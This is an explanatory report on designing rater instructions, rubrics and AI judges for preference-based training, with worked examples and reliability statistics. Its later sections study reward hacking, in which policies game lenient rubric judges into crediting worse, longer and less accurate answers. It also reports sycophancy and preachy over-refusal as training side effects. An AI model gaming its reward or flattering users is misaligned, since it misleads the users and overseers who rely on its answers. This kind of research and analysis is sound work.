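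A criterion also has to be something a rater can observe. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their model to be honest, but judging honesty requires comparing a model's outputs with its beliefs, which nobody could inspect. They used truthfulness instead, because raters can check statements against facts. They also stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because the answer depended too much on guesses about how the output would be used. For example, a toxic sentence is harmful in a customer chatbot but useful for training a toxicity filter. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group or contained violent content. These were easier to answer, but several of the faults were too rare in the data to show any reliable difference between models.

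Project Lily raises the same issue. One of its guides describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, Tom's Hardware's summary of the 404 Media investigation, adds that reviewers look for sycophancy, a patronising tone, too many emojis and "AI-speak", but don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team checks facts. That seems likely, but if nobody does, a fluent false answer can score well even though the guide asks for accuracy.

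### Ranking the criteria for conflicts

Raters given a list of criteria without priorities will set their own, often by whichever quality stands out in the answer. For InstructGPT's final evaluation, OpenAI told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness usually outweigh helpfulness. A less truthful or harmless answer could win only if the difference was slight, the answer was much more helpful, and the task was not in a high-stakes domain such as medical advice or loan applications.

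Suppose a user wants a plan for a weekend in Lisbon. One answer is a full hour-by-hour itinerary with the wrong closing time for one museum, and the other is two correct sentences. Under OpenAI's rule, raters should prefer the itinerary because it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. If the user wants help with a loan application and the fuller answer has a small error about who is eligible, raters should prefer the shorter answer because the stakes are high. A ranking that always put truthfulness first would favor the two correct sentences about Lisbon, which hardly anyone would want. OpenAI's rule avoids this, but raters have to decide for themselves what "much" and "slightly" mean.

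OpenAI used the opposite priority during training, with helpfulness first. This is odd, since Ouyang and colleagues say that they really care about truthfulness and harmlessness. They explain that putting those first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. The right amount of refusal differs between applications, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. They left these decisions for later work. The difficulty was real, but if raters followed their instructions, the reward model learned to favour an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused.

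Raters can also score each criterion separately, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for answers with mixed strengths and weaknesses. This gives the developer cleaner data about each quality, but someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts when combining the scores before training.

### Writing examples of hard cases

Two similar examples on opposite sides of a rule's boundary often show raters where it lies more clearly than a longer definition would. OpenAI told InstructGPT raters that an answer shouldn't assume facts the user hadn't supplied. If the user asks for a polite reply to an email, the model shouldn't make up that the user is busy this weekend but free the next. If the user asks for an email to Socrates, the model can make up a context. From these two examples, a rater can work out that invention is fine when the task calls for it.

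Some of the best examples show raters why an answer that looks right is wrong. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" sounds cautious, and a rater could mistake caution for truthfulness. Under OpenAI's guide, that answer fails because a truthful one would reject the premise. Project Lily has a similar example for its rule against ChatGPT presenting itself as a person. According to Tom's Hardware, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". Without the example, a rater might have marked down every use of "I".

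The InstructGPT examples mostly illustrate one criterion at a time. Raters also need examples of conflicts between criteria, which are harder to write because the developers first have to agree on how to resolve them. One practical source is the pairs of responses on which the people writing the instructions disagree. They can settle each pair and add it to the guide with their reason. If the list keeps growing, it becomes a rulebook or a rubric (a checklist of separately scored criteria), which has its own problems.

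### Picking the response format

Raters can compare answers or score them individually. Lambert describes scores as mostly supplementary. Scores and comparisons don't always agree. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher number. InstructGPT's raters scored each answer from one to seven, answered yes-or-no questions about specific faults, and then ranked all the answers. If a rater's scores contradict the ranking, the developer knows to recheck the item or the instructions.

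A comparison scale with an odd number of points lets raters mark a tie, while an even number forces them to choose. Forcing a choice gives the developer a preference for every pair, but some of those preferences will be close to random. OpenAI encouraged ties when answers were of similar quality.

A tie can also mean that both answers are equally bad. Kirk and colleagues found that most projects give raters no way to reject both, which they suggest may be a particular problem when judging harm. If both answers help with a bank robbery, the rater picks the vaguer one, and training raises its score. An "unsure" or "cannot judge" option is instead for raters who have no basis for a verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering one without penalising its use and tracking how often raters choose it, since a high rate suggests an ambiguous item or an unclear criterion.

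Written reasons take time but give information that a click can't. Project Lily's contractors read the conversation, summarise what they think the user wanted, and only then rate and critique several responses. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* gives the scale as one to seven. When two raters give different ratings, their summaries help show whether they disagreed about the responses or understood the user's request differently. Cox reports that contractors sometimes also see a digest of the user's earlier conversations, which should make the intent easier to guess, although most users probably don't realise that a person may read any of this.

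The developer also has to choose which answers to show raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if all the replies are secular, the first preference can't appear in the data. When models wrote four answers to everyday prompts by the usual method of independent random sampling, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used that method to build a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons, and raters explained their choice in writing for 44% of the judgements.

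### Piloting the text

OpenAI revised the InstructGPT instructions throughout the project, partly because some passages were confusing or inconsistent and partly because the researchers came to better understand what they wanted to measure.

A pilot needs raters who had no part in writing the instructions, because the writers could easily read past a mistake that would leave a new rater guessing. In its published guide for judging toxic text, OpenAI introduces a scale from 0 to 2, then asks raters to score "continuity", meaning how plausibly the output continues the input, from 1 to 7. Later in the guide, a continuity score of 2 means a plausible continuation, although 2 is close to the worst score on the seven-point scale. The 2 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

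Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that the developer collect a first batch of ratings, find the items and criteria that cause trouble, revise the text, and have raters judge again, repeating the cycle as needed. Developers can also check a question by rewording it. Raters should give much the same verdicts whether the question is "Is this response helpful?" or "Does this response assist the user effectively?" If they don't, the wording is affecting the result. The new version mustn't add a criterion, as changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would.

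For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the criteria and reached their verdicts. Interviews can expose misreadings that repeated questions won't. For example, a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same verdict each time a question is repeated.

Piloting costs money, and buyers of preference data already allow for some of that cost. In the contracts Lambert describes, the first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones.

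Frequent revision can also cause problems. Tom's Hardware reports one Project Lily reviewer's complaint that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. This is only one person's account, but the risk is general. If a developer reverses a priority halfway through and pools all the verdicts, the change will look like random disagreement between raters. Storing the version of the instructions with each verdict lets the developer later separate the effects of the revision from rater disagreement, and having raters redo a sample under the new instructions shows how much the revision changed their verdicts.

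### Broad or narrow wording

Bai and colleagues chose not to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let raters interpret the words "as they see fit". They were testing training methods, so they needed an exact definition less than a company releasing a product would. They also expect human feedback to help most where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, as with the backflip. In such cases, a long list of rules can make the ratings worse. Raters judging a letter of condolence may tick off every item and miss that the whole letter is cold.

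Anthropic's results give broad wording some support. Reward models trained on the raters' verdicts did far better than ordinary language models on the company's earlier test of whether a model can recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers. Bai and colleagues took this as confirmation that the models had learned what the researchers intended from the raters. The result suggests that these raters understood the wording much as the researchers did, but it doesn't show that a different group would have.

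The argument for wording criteria narrowly is that raters will supply their own definitions if the developer doesn't. Kirk and colleagues note that 20 people provided 80% of Anthropic's feedback. Those raters therefore largely determined what "helpful" meant, and nobody had written their definition down where others could dispute it.

It's less clear that narrow wording makes raters agree. Kirk and colleagues say that several projects with detailed instructions still had low agreement, including InstructGPT, whose raters agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call the same figure quite high for such a complex task. Two raters choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs. If each pair has a right answer and raters make independent errors, 73% agreement implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), which is decent but not impressive. Kirk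 and colleagues also list Anthropic's project both among those with detailed instructions and among those that left the terms to raters, so their comparison is weak evidence about which wording works better. A proper test would have similar groups of raters judge the same answers, with each group using one of the wordings.

How detailed the instructions should be depends on what the developer is trying to find out. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how people's tastes vary, so they surveyed 15,000 people across five countries and asked which response each person preferred. A detailed guide would have hidden the differences they were looking for. OpenAI, by contrast, wants ChatGPT to have a particular style, and raters can't be expected to guess its policy on emojis. Most projects include some questions the developer has already settled and some it hasn't. It makes sense to write narrow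 rules for the settled questions, explain the purpose of those rules, and leave the rest to raters' judgement. Kirk and colleagues ask researchers at least to document which approach they took.

### A worked example: the flawed business plan

A user plans to sell candles online and asks a chatbot for its opinion. Each candle sells for £12. Materials cost £5, postage £4 and advertising £6 per order, so the user loses £3 on every sale. The user expects growth to make the business profitable and intends to quit their job next month.

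Answer A warmly praises the idea and suggests names for the shop, but misses that the user loses £3 on every order. Answer B points out the loss and warns that selling more will make things worse, then adds that anyone serious would have done the sums. Raters would reach a different verdict under each of three plausible instructions.

| Instruction to raters | Likely verdict | What such verdicts would teach the model |
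|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer that this user would enjoy receiving more. | A | Praise people's plans, whether or not they work |
| Choose the answer that would leave this user better off in a year. | B | Look for serious flaws, and perhaps also be rude |
| Accept an answer only if it identifies any serious problem and treats the user with respect. If neither does, mark "neither". | Neither | Nothing from this pair, because ordinary training on comparisons needs a winner |

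Asking raters which answer the user would enjoy rewards sycophancy, which critics found in OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI used to ask raters which answer they would "rather receive". That question is more ambiguous, because some raters would rather have encouragement and others would rather know about the £3.

"Choose the more helpful answer" is even more ambiguous. Raters who take "helpful" to mean supportive will choose A, and those who take it to mean informative will choose B. If 60% of the raters are in the supportive group, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its Bradley-Terry score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If 60% are in the informative group, B leads by the same amount, even though the answers and the instruction are the same.

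Asking about the user's situation in a year gets the right verdict, but B differs from A both in finding the flaw and in being rude. As with the raters who chose longer answers, we can't tell from the verdicts alone which difference mattered. Let f be the value of finding the flaw and w the value of warmth. If raters choose B 80% of the time, the data determine only f − w, which is about 1.4, so the policy may learn to raise its score just by being unpleasant.

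The developer can separate the two by adding answer C, which explains the loss kindly and suggests a higher price or cheaper advertising before the user resigns. (The suggestions add a further difference, so a strict test would leave them out.) If raters choose C over B 73% of the time, w is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so f is about 2.4. The formula predicts that raters will choose C over A about 92% of the time, which the developer can check. If raters who judge by what the user would enjoy still choose A over C, B's rudeness can't be the explanation, and the developer should change the instruction.

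None of these instructions will help a rater who doesn't do the subtraction. That rater sees a friendly answer with some good ideas next to an insulting one, and will probably choose A whichever question the developer asks. Telling raters to check any figures in the prompt before reading the answers would improve the ratings of this pair more than a better definition of "helpful".

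## Turning general criteria into rules, checklists and written principles

A single verdict on the candle answers mixed two qualities, finding the loss and being polite. One remedy is to ask separately whether the answer points out the loss and whether it treats the user with respect. A language model can often answer such narrow questions in place of a rater. RAND, a research institute, found that its best automatic grader working from a rubric did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. Average errors across its graders still ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points.

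A checklist is also easier to inspect than a reward model. But someone has to write it, and the developer needs a way to tell whether an answer that meets every item is actually good.

### Rules judged one at a time

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), was an early attempt. Its developers broke good behaviour down into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. Some raters compared replies in the usual way. Others received a single rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. The developers used those records to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that a given rule was broken in a conversation. Sparrow's reward combined these estimates with the ordinary preference score, so a reply that raters would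 have liked could still score below another if it probably broke a rule.

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. That figure covers only the 23 rules Sparrow was given. The researchers wrote those rules themselves, with help from experts and from earlier work on the harms of language models, and said a better list would need input from more experts and from people affected by the system.

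OpenAI's rule-based rewards grew out of a problem with rater instructions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier effort to collect comparisons of replies to users who mentioned self-harm. The instructions were incomplete, and some raters favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Fixing a mistake like this normally means collecting the comparisons again.

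The researchers instead wrote short statements that are true or false of a reply, such as "contains a brief apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is

total reward = reward model's score + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f is one of those probabilities and each w is its weight. Nobody sets the weights by hand. The researchers wrote rules for which combinations of statements make a reply ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, had a model produce examples of each, and fitted the weights so that the total put the examples in the right order. If the policy on apologies changes, they can edit a rule and refit.

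The method scored 97.1 on a measure that penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals, while a version trained on human feedback scored 91.7. OpenAI's staff had defined the correct behaviour for this test, so the result shows that written rules conveyed their policy better than raters did, but not that the policy was right.

### A checklist for each prompt

A rubric written for one prompt can list what a good answer about chest pain should contain, which is too specific for rules that apply to every conversation. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. Each rubric item is worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI judge decides which items an answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the highest total available.

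Developers soon used the same kind of score as a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the calculation in a form that also handles undesirable properties:

R = (weight of good items present + weight of bad items avoided) / total weight

The result is always between 0 and 1, and the policy trains on it as it would on a reward model's score. The treatment of bad items affects the score slightly. A blank answer avoids all of them, so if they carry a fifth of the weight, it scores 0.2, whereas it would score zero under HealthBench's calculation.

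*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that rubrics could be used as rewards where no program can check the answer. According to Scale AI's summary of the work, the best model trained this way scored 0.3194 on a version of HealthBench. A model trained on an AI judge's plain numerical ratings scored 0.2489, so the rubrics brought a relative gain of 28%.

The judge for that best model gave each answer a single score against the whole rubric instead of using the formula. This left the trade-offs between items to the judge, and nobody can inspect the weights. HealthBench, the test, is also a set of rubrics. If rubrics tend to leave out some quality, a model trained on them could get worse in that respect without losing points on HealthBench.

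Who writes the rubrics also changes between testing and training. Physicians can write rubrics for 5,000 conversations, but Mahmoud and colleagues trained on more than 32,000 questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated automatically from reference answers. So the items in a training rubric often come from a language model, and quite possibly no one with medical knowledge has read them.

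### A worked example: the cold remedy

A user with a cold asks whether they can take a cold-and-flu sachet with their usual two paracetamol tablets. Most of these sachets contain paracetamol, so the user would be taking a double dose.

Answer A explains this and tells the user to take one or the other. It gives the daily limit and says to wait at least four hours between doses. Answer B says the combination is fine, then gives the same limit and interval, recommends rest and fluids, and explains when to see a pharmacist or doctor. Someone has written a rubric of four sensible items.

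| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the daily limit for paracetamol | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says to leave at least four hours between doses | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends rest and fluids | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says when to see a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 5 (50%) | 10 (100%) |

The dangerous answer gets full marks. The judge hasn't made a mistake, because B meets all four items. The writer forgot to include a warning about the sachet.

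Adding the warning as a fifth item may not be enough. If the warning is worth w points, A scores (5 + w)/(10 + w) and B scores 10/(10 + w), so A wins only if w is more than 5. With 3 points, the same as the advice about seeing a pharmacist, A still loses by 62% to 77%. With 6 points, A wins by 69% to 63%. Alternatively, the developer could make the item a veto, so that an answer without the warning scores zero whatever else it contains.

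Training would make this worse. An answer C that met the four original items and also warned about the sachet would tie with B at 100%, so the policy would get no extra reward for the warning. The developer could find the gap by showing A and B to a pharmacist, without the rubric, and asking which is better.

### Principles applied by an AI judge

Using a list of general principles avoids writing a rubric for every prompt. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 in *Constitutional AI*, and Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric-based rewards back to it.

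In the first stage of the method, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites the answer. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, and an AI judge picks one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. A typical principle is to choose the less harmful answer.

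The researchers recorded both which answer the judge chose and how confident it was. If the judge gives A an 80% probability of being better, the reward model trains towards 80%, just as it would if 80% of raters had chosen A. Judges that reasoned step by step before answering were usually almost certain, so the researchers limited their probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This limit caps the score gap from any one comparison at ln 1.5, or about 0.4, compared with 1.4 for an 80% probability. People still made the comparisons of helpfulness.

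Optimisation exposed weaknesses in the principles. Models trained for too long became preachy, or added the same soothing phrases to nearly every reply to a harmful request. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which helped. They also admitted picking the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and thought a wider group of people should write such lists in future.

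### Behaviour specifications in training

Developers now publish much longer documents, such as Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it asks for and keeps fixed rules for a few extreme cases, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic argues against relying on rules because a model may learn more from them than their writers intended. For example, training a model always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might teach it to generally put avoiding blame ahead of the person's needs.

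Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Its Claude models help produce the training data by writing conversations in which the constitution matters, writing answers that fit it, and ranking possible answers. The AI judge did the same ranking job in 2022, but it had a sentence to interpret instead of an essay.

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and planned to give it to researchers and raters as guidance for producing comparisons. It also said it was working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. Later that year, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described one such method in *Deliberative Alignment*, using OpenAI's safety policies. A model answered requests with the relevant policy in its prompt, and a judge that could also see the policy selected the good answers. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompt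 and fine-tuned the model on those answers, so that it learned to recall the rules while reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scored the final answers without seeing the reasoning.

It's hard to say whether documents like these are sufficient. A long explanation can guide a model in cases that no checklist covers, so a missing item does less damage, but it is also harder to find because there is no formula to inspect. Outsiders can dispute a published passage, but they can't see the comparisons an AI judge made using it, and different judges may interpret the same passage differently.

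### The cost of writing usable criteria

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers to report how often people fail to write usable criteria. It introduces a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. The labels had to depend on a stated criterion, so annotators wrote several criteria for each prompt, and three people then judged each pair of outputs by the stated criterion.

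The researchers discarded more than a third of the items, 23% because the criterion was invalid and another 15% because the judgements conflicted. This left 3,725 pairs. They must have started with about 6,000 if the 15% refers to the original total, or about 5,700 if it refers to what was left after the first cut.

Jin and colleagues therefore lost more data to bad criteria than to disagreement. The annotators were three computer science doctoral students with detailed guidelines, so haste or lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain the loss. A developer who budgets only for repeated judgements will probably set aside too little for checking the criteria.

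Discarding items with conflicting judgments also makes the task look less ambiguous than it is. Some conflicts come from carelessness, but others arise because reasonable people read a criterion in two ways, and users will still read it both ways after the item is removed.

For each training example, the researchers had GPT-4o write a criterion that would favour one of two existing answers, then had three other models check that it did. This gave them about 69,000 examples. The check can catch a criterion that doesn't favour the intended answer, but it doesn't show that any user would care about the criterion.

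### Earning credit that the answer doesn't deserve

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways training on a rubric can go wrong. The judge may give credit for items that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the items and still be bad.

To study the judge, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In each field, they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies scored the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in the scores came from the judge.

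The researchers then calculated what share, by weight, of the items for which the policy had just begun to earn credit all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Results on HealthBench, which was not used in training, were similar. The medical model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items. This was not enough, because optimisation pushes the model towards the kinds of answers the judge gets wrong, especially those it scores too generously, as it did on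 10% of the items.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. First, a judge may accept half of a compound item. In the cold remedy example, it might credit "rest and fluids" to an answer that mentions only fluids. Second, it may credit something the answer implies but never states, such as a daily limit. Third, it may accept any mention of the right topic, so that an answer that mentions a pharmacist satisfies an item about when to see one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A writer can prevent many mistakes in the first group by putting only one requirement in each item.

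### Meeting every item with a worse answer

Better marking would not have fixed the cold remedy rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem at scale. They compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the model they had started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without one.

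On seven-point scales, the trained model's scores rose about one point for completeness but fell nearly three for conciseness and roughly one each for relevance, factual correctness and overall quality. Its answers had become much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics had encouraged this. The researchers classified almost 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. The imbalance probably arose because a writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't list every way it might mislead.

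Expert authors reduce the imbalance without removing it. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, items about what to include still carry 76.1% of the weight.

Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rebalance a set of rubrics and train again, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. The comparisons without a rubric were also judged by a panel of AI models. The panel agreed with human experts on individual rubric items about as well as experts agree with one another, but that is little evidence that its overall preferences match theirs. Having doctors judge a few dozen of the same comparisons would help a lot.

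### When AI judges prefer AI writing

An AI judge with no rubric isn't a safe standard either. Meta's researchers tested one on academic writing and reported the result in a September 2026 blog post, which Novaknown covered in *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The full paper, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), followed in October.

Researchers took good computer science papers, removed one section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. An AI judge then chose between the replacement and the original, seeing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 took turns as writer and judge. Depending on the combination, the judge preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. They then had GPT-5.6 produce rubrics for the missing sections, and with those rubrics the AI version won every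 time.

The rubrics failed in a way similar to what Mahmoud and colleagues describe. They listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so a model can satisfy them by squeezing the whole paper into its introduction, while an author who deliberately saves the details for later loses points.

Calling the AI judges wrong assumes that the published section was better. The 63.5% to 84.6% range measures how often their choices conflicted with that assumption. The assumption is plausible for papers chosen for their quality, but published researchers sometimes write bad introductions. Li and colleagues didn't have people compare the two versions, so we don't know how often human experts would also have preferred the AI version.

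### Repairing the rubric or the training

Using a stronger judge is the simplest remedy, but it costs more and doesn't help with items missing from the rubric. A developer can also stop training before the gaming gets bad, if they can tell when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As long as the policy is learning to do what the rubric specifies, the two probabilities move closer together. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

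Testing such a warning requires knowing when the gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this possible by deliberately giving a judge a known bias. They can then watch reward and quality diverge, compare how easily policies discover different biases, and test whether an AI agent can spot the onset from the training logs.

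*Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the training itself by leaving out some of the rubric's items at random at every step. This makes it harder for the policy to specialise in the items that a judge marks too generously. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, describes it as a one-line fix that adds almost no overhead. But the method can only remove items, so answer B still scores 100% on the cold remedy rubric whichever ones it drops.

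Fixing missing items requires changing the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing defects before training starts, in addition to using methods such as dropout. The blog post *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* describes a simpler filter for rubrics generated from answers that people have already compared. A model writes items that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The developer then scores the answers with the rubric and keeps the rubric only if the scores agree with the human verdicts. A single verdict from a pharmacist that A is better than B would be enough to reject the cold remedy rubric, but the rubric would probably pass if the raters didn't know what was in the sachet.

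Li and colleagues avoid collecting new judgments by treating published expert writing as better than AI writing. They start with a prompt that tells a model how to write rubrics, then score both expert and AI sections with those rubrics. They show another model where the AI section scored higher, have it revise the prompt, and repeat the process. In a trial with 13 papers, the experts' average score on held-out papers went from 4.2 points below the AI's to 2.76 points above it. The revised rubrics gave credit for keeping to the section's purpose and for choosing what to leave out.

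The procedure might learn to recognise human authors instead of good writing. Li and colleagues told the revising model to avoid superficial clues, but the instruction doesn't ensure that it did. Sorting the human papers by quality gave them somewhat better evidence against this concern. The best papers led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points and the weakest by only 0.37, and there is no obvious reason why a detector of human authorship would produce that difference.

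They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on the new rubrics, and it learned to game them. After the first round, it scored 11.0 on the rubrics used in training, on a scale where human writing scores 10. On a second set that it hadn't trained on, its score fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0. Another round of training with both sets fixed this. The final model scored at least 9.6 on all three sets that the researchers made, including one they kept out of training.

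In the human check, which had only 38 blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. Chance would almost never produce such splits, so the training clearly made the writing more appealing to these readers. But the readers had designed the method, and they never compared the model's writing with the expert originals. The claim that the model writes nearly as well as the experts depends entirely on AI judges applying the researchers' own rubrics.

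The rubrics also missed that the model's sentences had become too long. The human authors averaged 17 words a sentence. Training raised the model's average from 13 to 27, while its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. The researchers then wrote a small program that scores features such as sentence length and punctuation, and multiplied the reward by that score. The average sentence fell to about 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

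## Selecting raters and measuring their reliability

Rubrics and AI judges reduce the number of human verdicts a developer needs, but the remaining verdicts matter more because developers use them to evaluate the rubrics and judges. Someone has to choose the raters and check their work.

### Choosing the people

Some questions need more expertise than others. Most adults can tell whether a reply is rude, but the cold remedy answers need a rater who knows what is in the sachet. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a 2024 dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, yet they put the six models in the same order. Crowdworkers alone would have been enough to rank those models, but the choice of rater matters for training because a reward model learns from the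 individual pairs.

Many projects test applicants before hiring them as raters. For InstructGPT, applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. Ouyang and colleagues looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and a score of six out of seven for the writing. A test like this favours people who judge as the researchers do, so it may exclude a careful applicant who has different views about what is offensive. It may also do little to make raters agree with one another. OpenAI later hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them, and its members agreed with one another in 77% of comparisons, against 73% for the screened group.

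In 2022, Anthropic chose its raters by how well they wrote and conversed, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. Anthropic's researchers agreed with these raters about 63% of the time, a level of agreement that Bai and colleagues called poor.

Personal background doesn't seem to predict a rater's consistency either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how erratically people scored harmful prompts. A developer who wants consistent raters will probably have to look at the ratings they produce.

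Pay and time limits affect how carefully raters work. At 50 cents a comparison, a rater earns $15 an hour by spending two minutes on each, but $3 an hour by spending ten, the average for WebGPT's raters. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to set realistic times, review unusually fast answers, and avoid pay schemes that penalise careful thought.

### Calibration rounds and hidden checks

A calibration round tests the instructions and the raters at the same time. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a typical one. Ten professional raters labelled the same 50 or so items, and the researchers clarified the guidelines wherever they had caused systematic disagreement. In the main labelling, five of the ten labelled each item without seeing one another's answers, so that their agreement would reflect separate judgements.

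Raters can do well in calibration and become careless a week later. To catch this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend hiding repeated items among the new ones. They suggest that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each rater's work, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that the rater doesn't remember the earlier answer. In a job of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, 500 repeats add $250 to a bill of $5,000.

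They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to raise suspicion about someone who clicks at random but too few to rank the other raters. If a rater gives the same verdict on 16 of 20 repeats, their true consistency rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

No single check catches everything.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening test | Applicants who lack the knowledge or ignore the instructions | People who take care only during the test |
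| Calibration round | Unclear instructions, and raters who have misread them | Problems that start later, such as tiredness |
| Hidden repeats | Random clicking, and verdicts with no settled opinion behind them | A rater who makes the same mistake twice |
| Hidden items with a known answer | Inattention, missing knowledge, deliberate sabotage | Poor judgement on questions with no clear answer |
| Several raters on the same item | A rater who often differs from everyone else | Errors that all the raters share |
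| Audit by an experienced reviewer | Weak reasoning, explanations copied from a chatbot | Anything the reviewer also gets wrong |

### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of items on which two raters agree. It can mislead, because raters who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

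κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Suppose two raters each decide whether to accept or reject 100 answers.

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 80 | 8 |
| Rater A rejects | 8 | 4 |

They agree on 84 answers. Each accepts 88 and rejects 12, so if they chose independently at those rates, they would both accept 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the answers and both reject 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 78.9%, and

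κ = (0.840 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.24

The raters may be fairly good even though kappa is so much lower than their 84% agreement. If they make independent mistakes, equally often on good and bad answers, the counts in the table imply that each is right about 91% of the time and that only about four of the 100 answers are bad. If the same raters judged a batch in which half the answers were bad, they would still agree on 84%, but chance agreement would fall to 50%, so kappa would rise to 0.68.

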